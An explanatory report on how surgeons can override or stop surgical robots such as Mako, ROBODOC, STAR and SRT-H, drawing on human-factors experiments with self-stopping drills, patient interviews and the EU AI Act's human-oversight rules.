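The evidence on soft-tissue damage is mixed. Four surgeons operated on 24 cadaver knees, using the robot on half, and two others graded the damage without knowing which method each knee had undergone. The robot significantly reduced damage to the posterior cruciate ligament, at the back of the knee. For the other four structures with reported results, the differences were too small to be reliable. Kayani and colleagues found less soft-tissue injury with the robot in living patients, but they compared 30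 manual operations with the 30 robotic ones the same surgeon did next, so other changes over time could have contributed.

A study by Byren and colleagues offers some evidence that Mako can help less expert surgeons, who may also be the least likely to notice a misplaced boundary. In the study, a surgeon with no specialist training in joint replacement who performed few of these operations had fewer badly placed implants in 19 robotic operations than in 41 manual ones.

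### Acrobot and handheld cutters

The earlier Acrobot also enforced a boundary while the surgeon moved the tool. Moses and colleagues describe it and other rivals in their patent, from a competitor's point of view. The surgeon moved the cutter by a force-sensing handle, and the motors resisted more strongly as the tool approached the boundary. The team had to fix the patient's leg in place because the system couldn't follow a moving bone. If the bone shifted anyway, the boundary would presumably have stayed where it was, with the same effect as a registration error.

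Handheld cutters don't restrain the surgeon's hand. The Precision Freehand Sculptor tracks the bone and the tool, and stops or retracts the cutter when it reaches bone that should stay. Moses and colleagues object that these interruptions slow the operation and can leave a rough surface. They add that the device doesn't prevent the surgeon from pushing the tool into delicate tissue.

A handheld cutter has some advantages they don't mention. Because no robotic arm is attached, a falling leg can't drag the tool down with it, and the surgeon can withdraw the cutter without unlocking anything.

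Stryker now uses a similar safeguard in another of its systems, Mako RPS. The surgeon selects a point on the tibia during registration, and the software generates a plane from it. Stryker says that crossing this plane deactivates cutting.

Mako's arm resists the surgeon before the saw stops, so the surgeon feels a warning and can often correct a slip without losing power. With a cutter that only stops or retracts, the interruption may be the first physical sign of the boundary. With either tool, a surgeon who thinks the boundary is wrong can't restore the cut by pushing harder.

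## Experiments on surgeons whose drill stops itself near critical structures

In a series of experiments, psychologists in Berlin and surgeons in Leipzig measured how a surgical drill that stops itself affects the people who use it. The drill works much like the handheld cutters that compete with Mako. The surgeon moves it freely, and the system cuts its power at the edge of a marked area. Its developers call this navigated control.

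When the drill stops itself, it stops cutting but doesn't resist the surgeon's hand. The surgeon still has to decide whether the stop was correct and how to respond.

### How the drill knows where it is

The experiments simulated a mastoidectomy, in which a surgeon drills infected bone out of the skull behind the ear. The surgeon works close to the facial nerve, the sigmoid sinus (a large vein) and the dura (the membrane around the brain).

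Before the operation, someone outlines the critical structures on a CT scan, and the software leaves them out of the permitted workspace. During the operation, a camera follows markers on the drill and the patient. The software keeps comparing the drill's position with the edge of the workspace and stops the drill when it reaches that edge. In *Automation in Surgery*, Luz, Mueller and colleagues describe the automatic stop as an advance on ordinary navigation, which only shows the surgeon where the instrument is.

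After a stop, the surgeon can pull the drill back into the workspace and carry on, or look at the navigation screen to find out what happened. The surgeon can also switch the protection off. Geißler, Wedekind and colleagues (2009) explain in *Analyse seltener Fehler bei der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion im Operationssaal* that the system then still shows the drill's position but no longer stops it outside the workspace. Surgeons may switch the protection off out of personal preference or because the situation in the wound has changed.

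This is an override in the strict sense, because with navigated control the surgeon can make the cut that the system was blocking. It is a fuller override than Mako's Free Mode, which turns the saw off before it unlocks the boundary.

### Fewer injuries but longer operations

In the first experiment, 14 advanced medical students and recent graduates operated on artificial skulls with sensors in most of the protected structures. None had done a mastoidectomy before. After two practice operations without assistance, each did one operation with navigated control and one without, in balanced order. They also had to press a foot pedal whenever they heard a tone, as a measure of their spare attention.

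| Measure | Without assistance | With navigated control |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury to a protected structure | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average time | 64 min | 100 min |
| Workload (0–20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration (0–20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Average reaction to the tone | 1.04 s | 1.15 s |
| Correct answers about the anatomy (out of 3) | 1.64 | 1.00 |

All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus, which the researchers had put in an unusual position, and would have been serious in a real patient. Three injuries are weak evidence, though, because if the assistance made no difference, all three would still fall on the unassisted side one time in eight. Better evidence comes from a senior surgeon who rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. The surgeon judged complications significantly less likely with navigated control but saw no significant difference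 in the overall quality of the milling.

The evidence on awareness is weaker than the last row suggests. The researchers interrupted each operation to ask questions about it. With navigated control, people knew less about the particular anatomy in front of them, but they could estimate the drill's distance from the protected structures just as well. They were also not significantly worse at recalling which steps they had completed or predicting how much time they needed.

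Participants' heart rates rose less with the assistance, although they found it very frustrating. The researchers attribute much of the frustration and extra time to stops unrelated to danger, such as when the camera lost sight of the markers. Participants couldn't tell immediately why the drill had stopped, so they had to look up from the microscope and check the screen.

Experienced surgeons also benefited from navigated control. In another simulated mastoidectomy, seven of them produced better results with less physiological effort when using it, though they too worked more slowly.

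### Learning with the drill and working without it

Surgeons who learn to operate with a drill that stops itself may never learn to avoid the nerve on their own. They might then damage it if the system failed or they had to switch it off.

The Berlin and Leipzig researchers tested this with 21 advanced medical students. In five sessions of about 90 minutes, ten practised without assistance and eleven practised with navigated control. All of them did the operation without assistance before and after the practice.

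Both groups improved by about the same amount. The first test had three injuries, one in the group that then practised unassisted and two in the group that practised with assistance. The final test had none. The students also knew more about the anatomy by the end, and their average error in estimating the remaining time fell from 11.2 minutes to 2.2. The researchers found no significant evidence that practising with assistance had reduced any of these gains.

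They suggest that the drill may have acted like training wheels, because it blocked bad movements while the students still navigated. The students could also see the bone directly, whereas surgeons who work through a narrow opening might rely on the navigation more and learn less.

The result is reassuring about beginners over a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about surgeons who have relied on the drill for years. In *Human Factors bei der Evaluation von Systemen der computerassistierten Chirurgie* (2006), Röttger, Schulze-Kissing and colleagues describe the experiment needed. It would compare the unassisted work of surgeons who had used such a system for some time with that of surgeons who had done the same number of operations without it. For ethical reasons, the surgeons would have to operate on anatomical models.

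The students also knew that the assistance was off. A surgeon who knows this can slow down and take more care. Missing or misplaced protection is harder to compensate for when the surgeon believes it is working.

### Trusting a protection that isn't there

With navigated control, automation bias could mean that a surgeon notices something that looks like the facial nerve but keeps drilling because the drill hasn't stopped itself.

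Röttger and colleagues discuss a related problem, complacency, in which people trust a system so much that they monitor it too little and miss its malfunctions. Complacency is more likely if the system seems reliable and the user is busy. They also warn that surgeons might offset the added safety by taking more risks. To test for complacency, they suggest working out which checks a careful user would make, and how often, then seeing how many surgeons make them.

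Surveys give some support to these concerns. *Human Factors Issues of Image-Guided Navigation*, by Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, reports a survey of surgeons about workload, awareness, trust and loss of skill. The Berlin group's survey research found some signs of over-reliance in about 20% of respondents. However, all respondents used navigation regularly, and people may not recognise their own over-reliance.

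The option to switch the protection off creates another risk, which Geißler and colleagues call a mode error. The surgeon believes the drill will stop at the boundary, but the protection is off. The foot pedal feels the same in both modes, so the surgeon may work quickly near the nerve, expecting the drill to stop. This could happen after frequent switching or after a complication has distracted the surgeon.

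Mako's order of switching avoids this mistake. A surgeon who forgets that the boundary is unlocked finds that the saw won't run. With navigated control, the drill keeps running, and the first sign of the mistake may be an injury. Navigated control's fuller override therefore needs a clearer display of whether the protection is on.

Geißler and colleagues designed an experiment to measure mode errors. Surgeons would mill coloured fields out of a plaster block, the green ones with protection and the red ones without, while the researchers manipulated the system. Their 2009 pilot, with five surgeons, only checked whether the set-up was realistic enough, so it gives no error rate. The surgeons thought the milling was realistic but rated the protected structures as less realistic, partly because no real patient was at risk.

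### Can people see that a registration is wrong?

Neither student experiment included a deliberately misplaced boundary, so the experiments don't show whether people would notice the kind of registration error that can make Mako's saw cut too deep.

In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this judgement more directly. Participants looked at X-rays of a vertebra with the computer's registration laid over them, and had to accept or reject the match. The participants were volunteers from a university population, not surgeons, and the analysis covered 18 of them. Half did the task in an office and half in a mock operating room, where a robotic arm with a wire attached acted out a needle insertion each time they accepted a registration.

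The participants were right 70% of the time in the office and 73% in the mock operating room, a difference well within chance. Random guessing would give 50%. The paper reports sensitivity and specificity but doesn't define which answer counts as positive, so the share of bad registrations that participants accepted could be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

People in the mock operating room felt that their decisions had more impact and reported being more careful. They clicked about twice as often (11.0 clicks against 5.5) but weren't significantly more accurate. This suggests that telling surgeons to be careful does little good if they can't see the error in the image. A display that marks the doubtful parts of a registration might help more, but participants didn't have one.

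Experienced surgeons might do better than these volunteers, but the volunteers' task was easier in some ways. They knew that some registrations were wrong, judging them was their only job, and they decided before the robot moved. A surgeon who has to override a robot must often make the same judgement while it is moving, without being prompted.

### What surgeons miss while following guidance

Surgeons can miss even an obvious problem if they aren't looking for it. People concentrating on one thing can fail to see another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

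In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013), 32 surgeons steered an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Seventeen used the ordinary video image, and the other fifteen used augmented reality, which outlined anatomical structures on the video. The researchers had placed two unexpected things near the target, a serious complication and a loose screw.

Twelve of the 17 surgeons with the ordinary image noticed at least one of them, but only one of the 15 with augmented reality did. The augmented-reality group was nevertheless more accurate, with a median distance from the target of 2.1 mm compared with 4.1 mm.

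The guidance improved the task it was designed for, but surgeons using it were less likely to see what it didn't show. This seriously weakens the argument that surgeons should be able to override a robot because they may see something it has missed. Five of the 17 surgeons without the guidance also missed both findings, so ordinary concentration on the task explains some of the misses.

Navigated control may not have an equally large effect. It doesn't draw outlines over the surgeon's view, and the first student experiment found only a weak effect on awareness. A virtual fixture that the surgeon feels through the handle may have a different effect. Few experiments have examined inattentional blindness in realistic medical settings, and much of the research concerns augmented reality or the reading of medical images.

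### Overruling a stop that was right

The opposite of automation bias is overruling a safeguard that is working correctly. The stops in the first student experiment show how a surgeon might come to do this. If most stops are technical faults, the surgeon can reasonably expect the next one to be a fault too.

The student experiments did not measure mistaken overrides, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how they could add up. Suppose the drill stops 50 times in an operation, 45 times for technical reasons and 5 times because it has reached a protected structure. The surgeon judges each stop correctly 90% of the time and overrides the ones that seem false. The expected number of mistaken overrides is

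5 × 0.1 = 0.5

per operation, or one every two operations. If the surgeon is right only 70% of the time, it rises to 1.5 per operation.

Training the surgeon to trust the drill more would reduce this number, but the surgeon would then also accept more false stops. With this drill, accepting a false stop mostly wastes time. On a robot that moves a tool by itself, accepting a wrong correction could injure the patient. Better tracking avoids the trade-off because it removes false stops without changing how much the surgeon has to trust the drill.

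### Warnings in place of stops

Another remedy is to leave the drill running and warn the surgeon, who decides whether to stop. A less automated system called distance control works this way. In 2015, the Berlin and Leipzig researchers had 18 surgeons do a simulated mastoidectomy with distance control, with navigated control, and with no navigation.

Distance control had the same benefits for patient safety and surgeons' physiological stress as the automatic stop, but smaller unwanted effects on operating time, workload and awareness. So for this task, the surgeons did not need a correction they might later have to override.

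In their review *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2016) also distinguish systems that inform the surgeon from those that intervene, for instance by disabling the instrument. They find that systems that inform improve safety and surgical outcomes and help surgeons identify anatomical structures.

A warning can't stop a sudden slip, and a surgeon can ignore it. A warning on a screen is also easy to miss when the surgeon is looking at the wound. *A Surgical Navigation System for Guiding Exact Cochleostomy Using Auditory Feedback* tried sound instead. In its clinical test, the surgeon could tell from the sound where the drill tip was during the step closest to the facial nerve, when the surgeon can't look away.

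However, a sound that depends on the registration will be wrong whenever the registration is wrong. Nerve monitoring relies less on the registration, because a probe stimulates the nerve electrically and the system measures the response, which depends on how near the nerve is.

*Prospective Validation of Facial Nerve Monitoring to Prevent Nerve Damage* tested such monitoring in sheep, using a robot that drills a narrow tunnel to the inner ear. In patients, the tunnel has to pass less than 0.5 mm from the facial nerve. The first eight tunnels were drilled to test the set-up. For the next 12, the surgeon relied solely on the monitor and aborted the drilling if it indicated that the nerve was less than 0.1 mm away. Scans and tissue samples showed that this prevented nerve damage.

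Twelve tunnels are a small test. A method that caused an injury in one tunnel out of five would still drill 12 without an injury about 7% of the time. But the study shows a practical way to help a surgeon intervene. The surgeon had only one signal to attend to and had decided beforehand how to respond.

*Retrospective evaluation of Facial nerve monitoring to prevent nerve damage* examined the method in patients. It found that, for two of the ways of stimulating the nerve, the weakest current that produced a response varied linearly with the distance to the nerve. It describes monitoring as a second, independent safeguard, useful because people can make mistakes when outlining the anatomy for the robot. The sigmoid sinus gives no electrical response, so the method would not have prevented the three injuries in the first student experiment.

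### Whether a few seconds are enough

The reaction times from the first student experiment give a rough idea of how quickly a surgeon could act. Participants drilling with navigated control took an average of 1.15 seconds to press a pedal after a tone, compared with 0.63 seconds when they had nothing else to do.

In the earlier example of a misplaced fixture, the tool reached a nerve 3 mm away in 0.6 seconds. The average participant would have reacted too late even while sitting idle and waiting for the tone. The slower version allows 3 seconds, so a reaction of 1.15 seconds leaves 1.85 seconds for the surgeon to judge whether the robot is wrong and for the robot to respond.

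Surgeons might react faster in an emergency than they did to the tone, because responding to the tone was only a secondary task and ignoring it harmed nobody. But they might also react more slowly, because the tone was easy to hear and required no judgement, while a robot that follows a misplaced path may give no signal.

With navigated control, the surgeon rarely has to override a stop within seconds, since a stopped drill does no damage. It is more dangerous if the drill keeps running because the boundary is in the wrong place. The surgeon then has no stop to override and must notice the danger and stop drilling.

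Time matters more with a robot that redirects the tool. Suppose a surgeon notices half of such a robot's wrong movements, judges 70% of those correctly and acts in time in 80% of the remaining cases. The override then prevents

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28

or 28% of the errors. A faster control that always worked in time would raise this to 35%. A signal that helped the surgeon notice 90% of the errors, with the original control, would raise it to 50%. Only the 70% is close to a measured value, and it comes from volunteers who had been asked to look for errors. With numbers like these, designers would gain more by making errors visible than by making the override quicker to use.

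## Overriding robots that perform a surgical task themselves

When a robot mills bone or places stitches by itself, it has no hand movements from the surgeon to correct. To overrule the robot, the surgeon has to interrupt it and then either change what it does next or finish the task another way.

Engineers call this arrangement supervised autonomy. The surgeon controls the robot intermittently and watches for most of the task, usually without a hand on the tool, and so can't feel any resistance when the robot makes a wrong movement. How much the surgeon can do after interrupting the robot varies widely between systems.

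### ROBODOC: milling bone to a plan

ROBODOC mills a cavity in the femur for a hip implant. The team plans the implant on a CT-based model and performs registration, much as with Mako. But a robotic arm with a high-speed cutter then carries out the plan, as St Mart, Goh and Shah describe in *Robotics in total hip arthroplasty* (2020). Teams have used ROBODOC in more than 17,000 procedures.

The surgeon watches the milling and can halt it with a stop button. If the bone has shifted, the team can repeat the registration and let the robot continue. If the robot has failed, the surgeon can finish the cavity with a hand rasp. But the surgeon can't redirect the cutter during milling, so the surgeon has a stop and a manual fallback rather than an override in the strict sense.

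In one randomised trial, surgeons had to fall back on manual surgery fairly often. The trial assigned 74 of its 154 patients to ROBODOC, and in 13 of those 74 (18%) the system failed and the surgeon implanted the joint by hand. With so few operations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 28%. Another group, which operated between 1997 and 2002, reported technical complications directly related to the robot in 9 of 97 hips (9.3%). Some of these may not have been conversions to manual surgery, and the group had complete follow-up for only 97 of its 143 operations.

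Switching from the robot to manual surgery need not leave the patient with a worse hip. *Active Robotics For Total Hip Arthroplasty* (2016) describes a US trial that found no difference in function between 65 robotic and 62 conventional operations. However, operating by hand from the start may be easier than taking over a half-milled bone.

In the 13 conversions, the robot had failed, so the surgeons didn't have to decide whether to overrule a robot that seemed to be working. The trial therefore doesn't show whether surgeons would notice ROBODOC milling in the wrong place.

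### STAR: stitching bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews together two cut ends of bowel. In a 2016 study of open surgery, the operator monitored every step, and 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested a newer version that works through small openings in the abdomen.

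In this version, the software generates two stitching plans and the operator chooses one. After each stitch, the robot takes a new image of the bowel. If any marker on the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, the software recommends a new plan. If a stitch misses or catches only one layer of tissue, the operator stops the robot, uses the screen to shift the tool's position by a few millimetres, and restarts the robot.

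This is close to an override in the strict sense, because the robot keeps working and places the next stitch where the operator wants it. But the correction often comes after a failed stitch, when the needle may already have made a hole.

Saeidi and colleagues counted these corrections, and compared them with how often surgeons inserted a needle and immediately pulled it back out:

| Tissue | Method | Stitches | Corrections per stitch |
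|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bowel | STAR | 118 | 0.17 |
| Synthetic bowel | Surgeons using a da Vinci robot | 139 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic bowel | Surgeons using hand-held instruments | 111 | 1.03 |
| Live pigs | STAR | 86 | 0.34 |
| Live pig | Surgeon using hand-held instruments | 21 | 0.43 |

On synthetic bowel, STAR placed 83% of its stitches without adjustment, which looks like a large improvement on 2016. In the four live pigs, it placed 66% without adjustment. The operator had to adjust the other 29 of 86 stitches, which is about seven per operation, or one every nine minutes. These adjustments averaged 3.9 mm and were at most 8.2 mm. Surgeons reposition needles too, so an adjustment doesn't by itself mean that the robot did worse than a person.

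Some errors were predictable. Of the 49 adjustments across the two settings, 26 were at the corners of the bowel, which are hard for the tool to reach. A supervisor who knows this can watch the corners more closely, though nearly half the adjustments were elsewhere.

Supervision also takes time. STAR took 62 minutes per pig on average, including 10 minutes of supervision and 8.5 minutes of planning. A surgeon using hand-held instruments on one pig for comparison took 26 minutes.

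The number of adjustments is a poor guide to the quality of the result. A week after surgery, two of STAR's four joins leaked, at 0.12 and 0.23 pounds per square inch. The other two, and the surgeon's, held up to the test limit of 1.2. One of the leaking joins was in the pig that had needed the fewest adjustments. Four pigs are too few to establish a pattern, but an operation with few adjustments can evidently still produce a weak join.

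### Why soft tissue is harder to supervise

Unlike bone, bowel swells, moves with breathing, and shifts when pulled. A robot operating on soft tissue will soon be working from an outdated plan unless it can update the plan as it works. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi, 2021) reserves level 3 of the autonomy scale for robots that can plan a task and update the plan while carrying it out. The supervisor of such a robot has to judge each new plan as well as the robot's movements.

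STAR also has to time its movements to the patient's breathing. To reach the bowel at the end of a breath, when the tissue is still, the tool starts moving at time

t = nT − d/v

where T is the length of a breath, n is the number of the breath, d is the distance to the target and v is the tool's speed. With a distance of 20 mm and a speed of 10 mm/s, to take invented figures, the tool sets off two seconds before the breath ends. It closes around the tissue and fires the needle at the end of the next breath.

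At 14 breaths a minute, the operator has about 4.3 seconds between when the tool arrives and when the needle fires. The tissue stays still for 1.14 seconds, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to pass through it. In the drill experiments, people needed 0.63 seconds to press a pedal after a tone even when they had nothing else to do, so an operator can't react in time to stop the needle once it fires.

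Saeidi and colleagues therefore required the operator to approve each firing in the live pigs. Approval works better than an override here because the robot waits for the decision. Approval is less necessary with ROBODOC because the robot mills bone gradually and the surgeon can stop it partway.

The operator also has to spot the error, which may be hard because STAR's software plans in three dimensions while the operator watches a flat image. Saeidi and colleagues consider this image sufficient for supervision because the robot detects the tissue and plans the stitches by itself. But the operator still has to judge from the image whether the tool has caught both layers of bowel. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add a sensor that would check this before the needle fires, so the operator would no longer have to.

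### SRT-H: corrections in words

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SRT-H, which learned its movements from demonstrations, on pig organs outside the body. It performed only the part of gallbladder removal that involves clipping and cutting the two tubes attached to the gallbladder.

The software has a planner, which generates an instruction in ordinary language from the camera images, and a second program, which turns the instruction into movement. The planner also determines whether the robot needs a normal task instruction or a corrective one, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and sends only that one to the movement program.

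The team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover.

SRT-H completed the task without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had encountered in training. It made mistakes but corrected them. In one case, the clip applier started moving to clip both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. Eight is still a small sample. A robot that failed in one of every four operations on average would complete eight in a row about 10% of the time. In The Robot Report, Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, calls the result "a proof of concept".

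A person can in principle replace the planner's instruction with a spoken or typed one, because the movement program takes instructions in language. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), presents spoken correction as a way to keep such robots easy to guide, and New Atlas reports that the robot can respond to commands from staff watching it. This would be an override in the strict sense, since the robot would keep working but follow the surgeon's instructions instead of the planner's.

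Nobody had to intervene in the eight tests, so they don't show how well spoken corrections work. Speech is also slow. At 150 words a minute, the seven-word instruction quoted above takes 2.8 seconds to say, and a tool moving at 5 mm/s would travel 14 mm in that time. Spoken corrections therefore suit errors that develop slowly, and the surgeon still needs a stop button for faster ones.

An instruction in words can also be misunderstood. "Closer" doesn't specify a distance, and the movement program may carry out the instruction badly. The software needs a fixed rule that the surgeon's instruction takes priority when it conflicts with the planner's output.

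### Live animals in 2026

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested machine-learning software on live rabbits. They trained it on 849 recordings of appendix removal with hand-held instruments in four rabbits, then used it to control two robotic arms in four others. The robot completed the operation in three of the second four.

The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, such as lifting or cutting the appendix. The software was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but its estimate matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, using the software's estimate instead of the correct phase had cut the success rate from 81% to 25%.

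The surgeon therefore stayed involved in the operation, even though the robot moved the instruments. The robot's three runs lasted between 15 and 34 seconds, so a surgeon who hesitated for a few seconds could have missed much of a phase.

Yee and colleagues put extra safeguards on cutting, because it can't be undone. The robot could cut with electric current only if the software requested it twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed and the operator's safety interlock allowed it, among other conditions. As with STAR's needle, it matters more that the operator can prevent the action than that they can interrupt it.

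In the fourth rabbit, the robot stopped at the hand-over because one arm was too close to its joint limits. The surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

Researchers also need to agree on how to count such cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, counts a task as assisted if the robot completes it after a human takeover, even if the robot does the final part alone. By that definition, if each of the STAR operator's adjustments counts as a takeover, none of the four pig operations was autonomous, although two-thirds of the stitches were. The survey recommends recording which parts of a task the human performed and which the robot performed.

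*EndoRSI* (2026) tested a robotic endoscope in windpipes outside the body and counted emergency stops as failures. The final version of its software succeeded in 21 of 21 attempts, compared with 9 of 21 for the first version. Counting stops as failures prevents a human rescue from being recorded as the robot's success, but it also gives an operator who wants the robot to do well a reason to delay pressing the button. Someone outside the development team would therefore be a better choice to operate it.

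### When taking over is unsafe

Interrupting the robot can be worse for the patient than letting it finish. If STAR stops with its needle partway through the bowel, the tissue keeps moving with each breath while the tool stays still, and the needle could tear it. The surgeon then has to complete the stitch or withdraw the needle before doing anything else. Even if the robot stops between stitches, the half-sewn join will leak until somebody finishes it.

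A robot that sews could have two stop controls, one that halts it immediately and another that lets it finish the current stitch first, but the surgeon would still have to choose the right one under pressure.

Taking over can also reduce precision. Yee and colleagues measured how far each instrument strayed from the point where it entered the rabbit's body, since a large deviation strains the surrounding tissue. Under the software's control, the deviation never exceeded 0.84 mm. Every reading above the 5 mm safety limit that day occurred while a person was controlling the arms. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the person may have been making larger or more difficult movements. Still, it shows that returning control to a human doesn't automatically make the instruments safer.

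If the robot is making a movement that no human hand can make, the surgeon needs a fallback other than finishing it by hand. Depending on the operation, the surgeon might withdraw the instruments or switch to a less delicate technique. The team has to choose the fallback beforehand and have the equipment for it ready.

The people in the room may not have the skill to take over from the robot. In their 2026 account of future robots, Yang and colleagues suggest automating the hardest parts of a procedure first. For a stroke, this would be steering a catheter from the aorta into the vessels of the brain. A local hospital could then treat the patient under a distant specialist's supervision, with staff trained in how and when to intervene. But the robot would be doing the part those staff are least able to do, so they could stop the catheter but might not be able to get it to the clot.

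### What patients expect

The patients whom Wu and colleagues interviewed similarly feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over when a robot failed. Wu and colleagues consider this fear justified and cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had worked with AI became worse at finding growths without it.

All 50 participants had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Their median age was 53, 62% were women, and 42% were Black, partly because the researchers deliberately recruited more women and people from minority groups. Twenty-three had undergone robot-assisted surgery, and eight didn't know whether they had.

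The interviews took place by video call between April and July 2025 and typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer first described current surgical robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development, then asked 32 open questions and 7 with fixed answers. Two researchers coded each transcript independently, and the team grouped the answers into themes.

All 50 participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They wanted the surgeon to stay actively involved and intervene if necessary. Thirty-seven (74%) said that, before agreeing to such an operation, they would need to know how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure.

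These patients valued the surgeon's presence because the surgeon was knowledgeable and could step in, so a surgeon in the room who couldn't take over would not give them what they wanted. Interviews like these are good for learning what patients assume and why, but fifty people from one hospital can't show how common such views are. The interviewers had also described the robots' benefits beforehand, which may have made participants more favourable towards the robots.

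Some participants also liked the idea that robots could bring specialised surgery to small hospitals. One woman had travelled four hours for her surgery. The stroke robot that Yang and colleagues envisage would spare patients such a journey, but the specialist would not be in the room.

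## What European and American rules and technical standards require

Neither European law nor the FDA plainly requires manufacturers to let a surgeon override a robotic correction. The closest either comes is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, which includes an override among the powers that a manufacturer may have to provide. But the article won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and some robots that correct surgeons may fall outside the Act.

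The table also covers the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and three documents from ISO and the IEC, which publish international technical standards.

| Rule or standard | Override | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | One of several options, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Yes, with the same qualification |
| MDR | Not named | Not named, but machinery law can require one |
| FDA clearance for class II devices | Not part of the general test | Not part of the general test |
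| IEC 80601-2-77 (robotic surgical equipment) | Not in the public description; full text on sale only | Not in the public description; full text on sale only |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 (degree of autonomy) | Guidance only | Guidance only |
| ISO 14971 (risk management) | Not named, but the manufacturer must weigh its risks | Not named, but the manufacturer must weigh its risks |

### When a surgical robot counts as high-risk AI

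Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

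Most surgical robots would meet the condition about assessment. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, and the EU's AI Board explain in a joint FAQ that all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need a third-party assessment (MDCG, 2025). A robot that cuts or sews inside a patient would almost certainly be in one of these classes. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption don't meet the condition.

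The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified that a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI-generated boundary around an artery qualifies because of its purpose. A guidance fixture meant only to make cuts more accurate might count as "performance optimisation", but it would still qualify if a fault could steer the blade into a nerve.

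The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify lane assistance software as a safety component if it could steer the car into a collision, even if the manufacturer intends it only to improve the driving experience. The draft also treats it as endangerment if an AI system "prevents a protective response". A misplaced boundary that keeps a surgeon from reaching a bleeding vessel seems to fit this description.

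A manufacturer can't avoid high-risk status by adding an override, because neither condition in Article 6 depends on how closely a person supervises the system. According to a summary on Mondaq, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft guidelines either.

### Boundaries that use no machine learning

Many virtual fixtures don't need AI. The software for a simple spring-like boundary follows only rules written by people, and Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes such systems. Article 14 therefore wouldn't apply to this boundary, even though it can block a surgeon as firmly as a learned one.

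However, software can count as AI without using machine learning. The 2026 amendment adds a list of AI types for the bodies that assess AI systems, and the list includes expert systems and systems based on "search and optimisation". Marinho and colleagues' hard constraints work by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. A controller that works this way must still meet the general definition to count as AI, but a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that its controller is exempt.

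A robot can also contain both kinds of software. Lee and colleagues found that only two of the 49 robots they counted had machine learning in their FDA submissions. It helped with tasks such as registration, camera control and measurement. If a learned program performs the registration and a fixed formula enforces the boundary, the registration program could be a high-risk AI system while the formula is ordinary software. Overriding the AI's output would then mean rejecting the registration, not moving the tool past the boundary.

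This is an odd result from the surgeon's point of view, because a boundary can be wrong however the software computed it.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The manufacturer can build them into the robot or specify measures for the hospital to take, such as keeping conventional instruments ready.

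The article then lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. For a surgeon whose robot makes corrections, the list could mean the following:

| Article 14 | Possible meaning for a robotic correction |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know how accurate the registration is and notice when it is wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that it is tempting to trust the boundary too much |
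| Interpret the output correctly | Tell which boundary is causing the resistance |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put the robot aside, or make the correction give way |
| Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Halt the robot in a safe state |

The requirements on understanding and interpretation cover much of the information a surgeon needs to judge a correction. But the article doesn't mention time, so an override could satisfy the list even if the surgeon has only 0.6 seconds to use it. A regulator might still object that nobody can oversee such a robot "effectively".

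The requirement on automation bias is weak because it covers only awareness, and the experiment by Cho and colleagues suggests that being careful isn't enough.

The article lists the power to override as one of several alternatives, so a manufacturer could argue that a surgeon who can put the robot aside and finish by hand can already "decide... not to use" it. On that reading, a command like Mako's Free Mode, which unlocks the boundary but switches off the saw, would be enough. On a stricter reading, only an override would be enough, because a surgeon can disregard a recommendation on a screen but not a force that stops the tool. Courts haven't chosen between these readings because the article doesn't apply yet.

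The stop requirement is clearer, but what counts as a "safe state" depends on the task. A bone saw is usually safe once it stops, but a suturing robot stopped mid-stitch may not be. The article allows a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, which could mean that the robot finishes the stitch before stopping.

### When the rules apply to medical devices

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley (2026) reports. It moved the start of the high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the delay at twelve months.

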